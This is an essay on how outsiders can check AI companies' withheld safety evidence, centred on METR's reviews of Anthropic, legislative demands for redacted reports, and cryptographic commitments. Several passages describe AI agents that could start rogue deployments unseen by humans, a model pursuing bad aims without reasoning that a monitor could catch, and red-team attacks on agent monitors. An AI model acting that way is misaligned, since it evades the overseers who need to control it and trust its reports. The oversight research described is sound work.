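Anyone who chooses the readers of a secret file will tend to pick insiders. Governments prefer people who already have clearances, often their own former staff, and companies prefer people they know. These may well be the most competent reviewers available, but they are also likely to share the assumptions of whoever chose them and to want to be invited back. Outsiders such as 1a3orn, who writes under a pseudonym, face further obstacles. They would have to give their names to join even an ordinary confidentiality ring, and getting a security clearance can mean months of questions about money and foreign friends.

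A skeptic who accepts access to withheld evidence also gives up some freedom to argue. Soghoian understands that the people who know about the unpublished discoveries have sworn to keep them secret and risk losing access to the most important event in their field if they speak out. Academic cryptographers have mostly been quiet, and outsiders can't tell which of them are bound by a promise and which know nothing. When a well-known critic goes quiet after a briefing, some people will conclude that the evidence was convincing, and they may be wrong.

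The restrictions can apply even to public information. In April 2011 WikiLeaks and several newspapers published hundreds of secret files on Guantánamo prisoners. The government warned the prisoners' lawyers that the files were still classified, so the lawyers could not freely discuss them or read them on their own computers, although the public could. In June it let the lawyers view the files on their own computers, but not save or print them.

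Restrictions of this kind can last for life. In 1977, Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without showing it to the agency first, even though he had promised to. The government did not claim in court that the book contained any secrets, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that he had to hand over everything he had earned from it. Someone in Snepp's position has good reason to consult a lawyer before writing about a subject, and a scientist who reads a secret threat model might sensibly avoid the whole topic.

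The AI companies that now let in evaluators such as METR also face the practical risk that any extra reader might leak. If each reader independently has a 1% chance of leaking in a year, five readers give a 5% chance of at least one leak, and sixty give a 45% chance. A leak is also harder to trace among sixty readers. The company can give each reader a slightly different copy so that it can trace a leaked page, but this doesn't work for an idea that someone mentions in conversation.

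An idea can also reach the public without a leak. If an elliptic-curve specialist who had read the unpublished findings later posted a related theorem, colleagues might suspect a breach of the rules even if the specialist had proved it independently. An AI system might also find the same theorem without access to the secret, and investigators would have trouble telling independent discovery from a leak.

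## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

A few AI companies now let outsiders read evidence that they will not publish. The best-documented arrangements involve METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. Like the experts in a confidentiality ring, its staff promise secrecy before reading the evidence. But neither a court nor an opposing party chooses them, and the company can usually cut material from what they publish.

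### How a review works

The company first gives METR access, which can mean an unredacted internal report, written answers to questions, interviews with staff, or the use of an unreleased model. METR writes up its findings, including the secret material, and the company marks the non-public information it wants removed. METR then publishes the rest with a redaction statement, a note on whether its conclusions depend on anything removed.

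METR also restricts what its own staff know. METR (2026) sorts non-public information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers working directly on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes a leak less likely, but fewer colleagues can check the work.

Courts rarely give outsiders anything as useful as a redaction statement. In the Palestine Action appeal, the public knows that the Court of Appeal wrote a closed judgment but not how much of the result depends on it. If METR says that nothing important is missing, a skeptic can treat the published argument as complete and attack it. If METR says that something important is missing, the skeptic at least knows that the conclusion rests partly on trust.

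### The sabotage review of October 2025

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on "sabotage risk", the danger that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's staff had access to the report with and without its redactions, and to a critique by one of Anthropic's own teams. They also asked the company whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report, and sent it a checklist of assumptions that they expected the argument to depend on. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist.

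Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR had to consider how extensive they were, whether the stated reasons were good, whether they balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions small and justified. They covered topics such as how Anthropic trains its models and filters their training data. The company had marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers could tell which arguments were incomplete.

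Only two of the redacted items mattered to METR's assessment. One was an estimate of how much more "effective compute" Anthropic had used to train Opus 4, a measure that combines raw computing power with improvements in method. The other gave details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this material. The company instead added a statement that it had shared both items with METR, without telling the public what they contained.

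The review also improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, largely because Anthropic had fixed some of them. METR's main remaining objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims "instinctually", without writing out reasoning that a monitor could catch, but METR still agreed that the risk was low. It acknowledged at the time that its methods would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review.

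### A missing answer counted as a no

METR reviewed two more Anthropic reports in the spring of 2026. The March review covered a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR again had the unredacted text (METR, 2026). In May, METR published a review of Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development.

METR agreed with the conclusion of that argument but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its employees used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about risk, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

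The miscounted answer was a small mistake, but nobody could have found it from the published summary alone. METR also judged the argument separately from its conclusion, a step that reviewers of secret evidence can easily forget.

Anthropic made no redactions to this report for METR to comment on. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the report still relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and survey results that the public could not see. METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave them out. A company can therefore withhold much of its evidence without redacting anything, by never including it in the report.

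### Four companies and a silent exit

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR studied whether the AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw reasoning. The companies also answered questions about how they monitored their agents. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies chose which non-public facts it could release, METR wrote a public report on all four.

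METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve this public report, which gave METR more independence than it had under earlier agreements, when it needed approval for some of its evaluations.

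METR listed other concessions it had made. A company could leave the project silently, for any reason, until it approved the release of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public facts about themselves, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged that a number of interesting supporting details were removed without telling readers. It also dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

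The silent exit need not make a favourable report less credible, although it sounds like the worst of these concessions. Suppose a review finds a fault at 80% of companies that control their agents badly, wrongly finds one at 10% of companies that control them well, and every company that gets bad news withdraws. A well-run company then gets a favourable report 90% of the time, and a badly run one 20% of the time. Those rates would be the same if no company could withdraw, so in both cases a favourable report raises the odds that a company is well run by a factor of 4.5.

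The exit option lets companies hide unfavourable reports. If an outsider thinks a company has a 50% chance of being well run, a published fault should lower that to 11%. But suppose half of all companies never take part and nobody knows which ones joined. If a company exits to avoid publication, the outsider sees only that it has no report. Well-run companies have no report 55% of the time and badly run ones 90% of the time, so the outsider's estimate falls only to 38%. METR could fix most of this by naming the participants at the start, because a company's exit would then be visible and nearly as informative as the report it avoided.

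Letting companies withdraw also skews any general claim about the industry, since the companies with the worst results may be missing. METR's report would look the same if a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn.

Favourable reports lose value if the threat of withdrawal makes the reviewers gentler. In the example, if they reported faults at only 50% of the badly run companies instead of 80%, a favourable report would multiply the odds by 1.8 instead of 4.5. METR stands by its conclusions but wrote that its need for good relations with companies influenced the design of the project and smaller decisions, such as how hard to resist a redaction.

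Besides reading documents and conducting interviews, outside evaluators can use their access to attack a company's safeguards. METR's *Updates* page records that one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and the research group Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. Such tests depend less on what the company chooses to put in a document, because the evaluators can observe whether an attack works.

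### Employee-like access

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down and to give embedded evaluators lasting access like an employee's. He committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not the others did. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive this access. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and talking to other organisations.

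Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators could read that information and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. Anthropic hoped they would come to understand its systems about as well as it did. It thought evaluators needed expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluated.

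The day before, METR had published principles for its risk assessments. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) described how they worked. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. In the spring project, METR had told readers about a redaction only if it thought the redaction was highly relevant.

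Some work was still being published under the older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of the company's August 2026 risk report after reading only the internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication. Outsiders know this only because the reviewers told them. If Anthropic had vetoed the review, outsiders would not have found out, much as they would not find out about a silent exit.

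### The assessment of Anthropic's research speed

In its most thorough review so far, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company whose models help build better models could advance faster than outsiders can follow. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, so the review took roughly half a year of one person's work. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

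*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got better access than it had expected. METR's staff could see benchmark scores for unreleased models and ask researchers what the numbers meant. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Such tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old pace.

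The published part of the evidence came mainly from an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, so the company had made nearly two years of progress in one. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions about task difficulty, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

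Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was. METR's estimate was also only 1.4 times when it included other developers' models in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations: the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR was confident the acceleration had not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It thought causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On a simple reading, if the pace had doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause.

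Employees' impressions were much more dramatic. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now tried many more of them. But an experiment that is quick to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and it may still fail.

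### What METR could not discuss

METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Skeptics can dispute all of the published figures, but those figures did not persuade METR most. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, METR could not discuss key intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a company gets from the same computing power), or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR said that the table and the notes in its text covered every redaction important to its conclusions.

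The missing analysis of bottlenecks is probably the biggest loss for a skeptic. According to Mowshowitz, one of METR's central conclusions was that it had seen no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Many people who doubt forecasts of runaway AI progress expect such an obstacle, for example slow experiments or scarce computing power. These skeptics can't tell from the published text whether METR considered the obstacle they have in mind, or how good its reasons were for dismissing it.

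METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. That is more cautious than Mowshowitz's reading, which was that METR was implying it had a stronger case than it could publish. So the redacted evidence probably wouldn't settle the matter, but other experts might interpret it differently, which is a reason to let more people read it.

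METR told its readers that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, largely agreed with METR's conclusions. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

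This case is harder to judge than the lattice results Anthropic showed to cryptographers, because people who read those reviewers' assessments could soon read the papers too. A safety reason for the secrecy would be consistent with Amodei's public argument that the industry is moving too fast, but Anthropic would have just as much reason to redact if it cared only about keeping its lead.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

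METR had also read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, as Brinsa describes. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2.

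METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public sentence was true, but it was also consistent with a figure of 1.3, and it left out the possibility that the true figure was above 2. Buyers in Grossman's model assume the worst that a statement allows, so they would have correctly read "not yet by a factor of 2" as "only just below 2".

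The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to watch for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed the policy's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the November assessment alongside the policy and wrote that the company seemed to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

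An outsider could have made this comparison only by reading the private version. The comparison required no great expertise and revealed nothing about how Anthropic trains its models. An evaluator who only checked a company's public summary against its private original would be useful, as the 2002 summaries of Iraq's weapons programmes showed.

### Is METR a check on Anthropic?

When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, he compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic to be independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges also thought the proposal looked like an attempt to evade real oversight.

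METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. During the November assessment, one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

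METR has nevertheless published conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic. It called the evidence in one report inadequate, caught the miscounted survey answer, and said publicly that most of its best evidence was missing. These are better signs of independence than a declaration of interests. But the main finding of the November assessment was not clearly against Anthropic's interests. News that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before may alarm regulators, but it may also attract investors, and METR published it in the month Anthropic first sold shares to the public. A finding that a finished model was too dangerous to release would be a much harder test for both METR and Anthropic.

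The objection about staffing may weaken, since METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But a team of two or three people must still choose carefully which of a company's thousands of documents to read, and Anthropic's employees know far better than the team which ones are awkward.

METR lacks a judge's authority. Midway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety research and making its models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not reached any conclusion on this. A judge could have insisted on the check or drawn an adverse inference. METR could only tell its readers that the check had not happened, although this was much better than leaving silently. A company can also decline a review altogether. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI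 transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

METR wrote that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A reader of the spring report commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". Anthropic's public promises may have given METR a little more leverage. If METR now resigned in protest, people would notice, as they did when 25 special advocates refused new cases. But the special advocates had no competitors, whereas Anthropic already works with two other evaluators and could turn to whichever is least demanding.

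### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Six weeks before METR published its assessment, Ajeya Cotra, a member of its staff, argued in a personal capacity that verdicts from evaluators were not enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026), she accepted that outsiders would have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but argued that they should not also have to trust it to make the right judgement on difficult scientific questions. She thought a good report would let readers form their own view.

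Cotra's argument starts from how little anyone knows about the risk that humans will lose control of AI. An auditor can verify a company's accounts because accountants agree on what the accounts should contain. But AI companies make safety claims that are too vague to confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore thought that it was premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", and that evaluators should act more like scientists, who look for new evidence and publish it.

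She argued that publishing the evidence would help the companies learn from one another. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share detailed information in private, so they mostly learn about each other's safety work from public papers, which rarely contain enough detail to copy. Publication would also bring in scientists outside the companies, who could be harmed by a catastrophe but have much less to gain from moving fast. Finally, it would let people judge the evaluators, because nobody can tell from a verdict alone whether an evaluator investigated well. When only the verdict is published, a company can get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

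Anthropic and Cotra disagree less than they seem to. She accepts that evaluators must redact some material to protect companies' intellectual property, and METR withheld its own prompts and code when it investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to publish evidence as well as conclusions. They disagree about how much evaluators should publish, and the answer may depend on the subject. A detailed account of how a company monitors its agents would mostly help its rivals be safer, but one of how it sped up its research would mostly help them go faster, even if it is also the best evidence about the risk.

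The November assessment fell well short of Cotra's standard. She had written that a careful reader's interpretation of METR's report on the hacking incident would be about as good as her own. Readers of the assessment had a range of figures from one index, and METR's word that other evidence supported the same conclusion. They would have more reason to trust METR's word if they could see how often its judgements on withheld evidence had proved right. Anthropic could help by setting a date for releasing the redacted passages, since last year's training methods are usually worth much less to a rival than this year's. The public could then check METR's reading of those passages, though too late to help with decisions people have to make now.

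### Legislators ask for the full report

On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White. In *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, Faisal (2026) reports that Byrne asked for the full version of METR's assessment or some other form of access to the missing material. He also asked for the basis for each redaction, and gave the company a week. The committee was already holding an inquiry into AI and had questioned senior staff from Anthropic and three other companies in October.

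White refused on the day of the deadline. He wrote for Anthropic in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White 2026) that the material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. He gave one general reason for all the redactions, although Byrne had asked about each one. The American judges in Parhat's and Haji Zada's cases had rejected such general reasons from the government.

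Byrne wrote again the same day. In a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), he asked for the unredacted report, in confidence, by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it confidentially to a parliamentary committee. He also said that the company's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies were putting competition with their peers ahead of public safety.

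The second request is much harder to refuse, because Anthropic's stated concern is what rival developers might learn, and members of Parliament do not build AI models. If the company now declines, outsiders will have better grounds for an adverse inference, as the WTO's Appellate Body had when Canada withheld its contracts despite an offer of confidentiality. The inference would still be modest, because Anthropic could have other reasons to decline. A committee with many members and staff could leak, and the company might reasonably prefer to offer a supervised reading to one or two people. It might also fear that legislators in a dozen other countries would then ask for the same access.

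Commons committees can demand documents, but they have little power to punish anyone who refuses, especially a company based abroad. The United States Congress has more power, because it can refer a refusal for criminal prosecution and does not have to accept trade secrecy as an excuse. Kelsey Piper proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz endorsed the idea. He wanted Congress to see METR's report and everything else that Amodei and the company know. Members could also question people under oath, which would partly address the problem of evidence that is never written down.

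A committee that gets the report will still need a cleared expert, not chosen by Anthropic, to help assess it. Few legislators could tell whether an estimate of algorithmic progress is sound, and METR's own staff found the redacted evidence hard to interpret. The members could check simpler things themselves, such as whether the removed passages really concern training methods, whether any are merely embarrassing, and whether METR's table describes them fairly.

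### What the law lets companies redact

California and the European Union have both written rules about what AI companies may withhold from their safety documents. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part.

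SB 53 lets a developer redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. That information could matter a great deal in a later investigation. Canada's intelligence service destroyed original notes that would have mattered in the same way.

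The law also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. The state therefore learns something about models the public has never seen, but it relies on the developer's summary of the evidence.

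The European Union published a code of practice in July 2025 to help companies comply with its AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models by the time the model goes on the European market, although they can get a short extension. They may not redact the report unless a national security law requires them to. They have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks. The summary can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the companies' safeguards.

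The code also expects companies to bring in qualified independent evaluators. Companies can skip this if a model is at least as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if they have searched properly and found nobody suitable. Officials at the AI Office must keep what they read confidential, and the AI Act lets them demand further information and carry out their own evaluations. This gives them some of a judge's powers, which METR lacks. But a company must give them the report when it releases a model, and the models that most interested METR in the autumn of 2026 were ones Anthropic was using internally and had not released.

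Neither SB 53 nor the European code would give Byrne what he asked for. They require developers to publish or submit certain documents, but METR's assessment is not among them because it was a voluntary project. Britain has no equivalent law.

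## Checks that need no access to the evidence

Most people who doubt an AI company's claims will never get a security clearance, on-site access to the company or a seat on a parliamentary committee. They can still test parts of a claim, usually with a little help from whoever holds the evidence. The holder can seal a document now and open it later, prove one narrow fact about a secret without revealing the rest, or publicly predict what should happen by a certain date. Anyone with enough money can also run a harmless experiment that resembles the dangerous one.

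### Sealing a document

A hash function is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly recover a file from its hash or find two files with the same hash.

Someone with a secret threat model can therefore write it down, compute the document's hash and publish only the hash. When they release the document, anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the published one. If the hashes match, the document existed by the day the hash was published, and nobody has altered it since. Cryptographers call this a commitment.

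The sealed file has to be hard to guess. If a company sealed a file containing only the name of a broken encryption method, an outsider could hash the name of every common method and see which one matched. Adding a long random string to the file prevents this.

A matching hash doesn't show that the document is true, since the holder can just as easily hash a mistaken threat model or invented data. The holder can also hash many documents and later reveal only the ones that look good. For example, a forecaster who hashes both a "yes" and a "no" prediction can always reveal a correct one. Outsiders therefore need to know how many hashes the holder published and what happened to the documents it didn't reveal.

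### Anthropic's sealed software flaws

Anthropic used commitments when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. More than 99% of them had no fix yet, so describing them would have helped attackers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published 15 hashes of reports and working attacks concerning web browsers, operating systems, a smartphone's lock screen and other software. They promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. They acknowledged in a footnote that the sealed files "could be empty".

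In mid-July the post still showed all 15 hashes. This probably didn't break the promise, because Anthropic had found the flaws in roughly the month before the announcement, which puts the earliest deadlines in late July. In May the company also started a much larger public ledger of sealed findings. Readers can't use it to check whether Anthropic has since opened the original 15, because its hashes are longer and come from files in a different format.

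Anthropic (2026) listed 7,349 entries in the ledger on 2 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that 217 of them, about 3%, were marked as fixed. That count is the best available guide to how many entries Anthropic has opened. Another 419 entries were marked as withdrawn and 1,654 as duplicates. Anthropic knew of 629 fixed flaws, so many of those were apparently still sealed, perhaps partly because the company generally waits 45 days after a fix before it publishes the full details.

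If Anthropic withdraws an entry before opening it, the public sees only the hash and a date. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) gives several innocent reasons for withdrawing an entry, such as an edit that produced a new hash or learning that somebody had already reported the flaw. Outsiders can't distinguish these from an embarrassing false alarm. But Anthropic's policy is never to remove a hash, so they can at least count the withdrawals.

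The dates in the ledger are weaker evidence than they look, because Anthropic states that they come from its own records and may be earlier than the hashes. One opened entry, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan* (2026), concerns a flaw in Botan, an encryption library, that let an attacker impersonate any website. The entry dates the commitment to 28 March, but the sealed file includes its own creation time, 14 May, so nobody could have computed its hash in March. Botan's developers had already released a fix by 14 May, and they could confirm when Anthropic's report reached them, which would be better evidence than the hash. The date of the 15 hashes in the April announcement is easier to verify, because thousands of people could see them that day.

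Once an entry is open, other people can judge whether it is right, which they cannot do from a hash. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the severity ratings that Claude and the software's maintainers gave to the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Garrity, who works for a security company, also cites the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a common tool for transferring data. Of five flaws that Mythos reported in curl, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability.

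*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, June 2026) criticizes Anthropic for withholding details of its findings and just saying "trust us". Hash commitments answer this criticism only in part, because readers still have to trust the company until it releases the files. That works fairly well for software flaws, which are usually safe to describe once people have installed a fix. A method of making a virus may never be safe to describe, in which case nobody could ever check it against the hash, and the hash would be of very little use.

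Cryptographic commitments would suit commercial secrets better. For example, Anthropic could publish a hash of METR's unredacted assessment. If it released the redacted passages two years later, readers could check that nobody had changed them since.

### Comparing warheads without learning their design

Countries that agree to dismantle nuclear warheads have to show inspectors that the warheads are real without revealing how they work. One solution is a machine that measures a supposed warhead and displays only a green or red light. The country then has to trust that the machine won't leak the measurements, and the inspectors have to trust that nobody has rigged it to show green. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that such machines make inspections more complex and are hard to certify.

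In one proposed method, the machine never records the secret. The method uses an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) describe as sharing no knowledge beyond the validity of a claim. Here, the claim is that a test item matches a reference item that both sides accept as genuine.

During the inspection, neutrons pass through each item into an array of detectors, which form tiny bubbles when neutrons hit them. Normally the bubbles would make an image of the warhead's interior. To prevent this, the owner secretly preloads the detectors with the "negative" of the reference item's image. If the reference item would add 1,200 bubbles to one detector, the owner preloads that detector with 3,800, for a total of 5,000, and sets up all the others to reach the same total.

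If the test item matches, the inspector finds about 5,000 bubbles in every detector. The inspector knew this number in advance and so learns nothing about the design. If somebody has removed material from the test item, more neutrons may get through and some detectors may reach 5,300, well outside the normal random variation of about 70. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) calculated in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* that the method could detect such removals reliably.

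The owner could cheat by loading one array with the negative of a fake warhead. To prevent this, the owner has to prepare the arrays before the inspector randomly chooses which one to use with which item. A cheat has a 50% chance of being caught in each round, and a 1 in 32 chance of escaping detection for five rounds. Glaser and Goldston (2015) give the confidence after five rounds as 95%. By the odds rule, if genuine items always pass, five successful rounds multiply the odds that the items match by 32, whereas someone who reviews a secret file by reading it could not demonstrate a comparable figure.

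However, the method shows only that two objects match. If the reference item is a fake, an identical fake will pass.

A disputed threat model is much harder to prove this way because there is no agreed reference to compare it with. The holder of the evidence and the skeptic disagree about whether one event would lead to another, such as whether better advice from a chatbot would get a novice past a difficult laboratory step. They can't settle that by measuring the holder's file, and they may not agree on what would count as an answer.

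Zero-knowledge proofs could let outsiders check some of the arithmetic. A company could publish a hash of a trial's results, then prove that a published average came from those results without revealing them. But it could not use such a proof to show that the participants were novices or that the tasks resembled an attack.

### Harmless stand-ins for dangerous work

A skeptic can test some of a threat model's assumptions without seeing the threat model itself. Many warnings about AI and biological weapons assume that a chatbot can help an untrained person do laboratory work. Researchers can test this assumption with harmless materials and publish the results.

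Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The other group could use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, but the researchers blocked chatbots. 1a3orn had found that the 2023 experiments lacked this comparison.

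The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks, which together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that carries a gene for a green fluorescent protein. The participants received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

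Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but this difference could have been chance. For 21 of the 22 smaller steps in these tasks, a larger share of the AI group succeeded. The researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

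The main result is weak evidence against a moderate effect, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, their trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%. So someone who thought a doubling and no effect were equally likely should lower the probability of a doubling only from 50% to about 40%. Someone weighing a tripling against no effect should go from 50% to about 22%. (This counts only the lack of a significant difference, not the fact that the AI group did slightly worse.)

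On computer-based biology tasks, AI made a much larger difference. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI beat those without it on seven of eight sets of tasks, and beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But the AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best out of the models.

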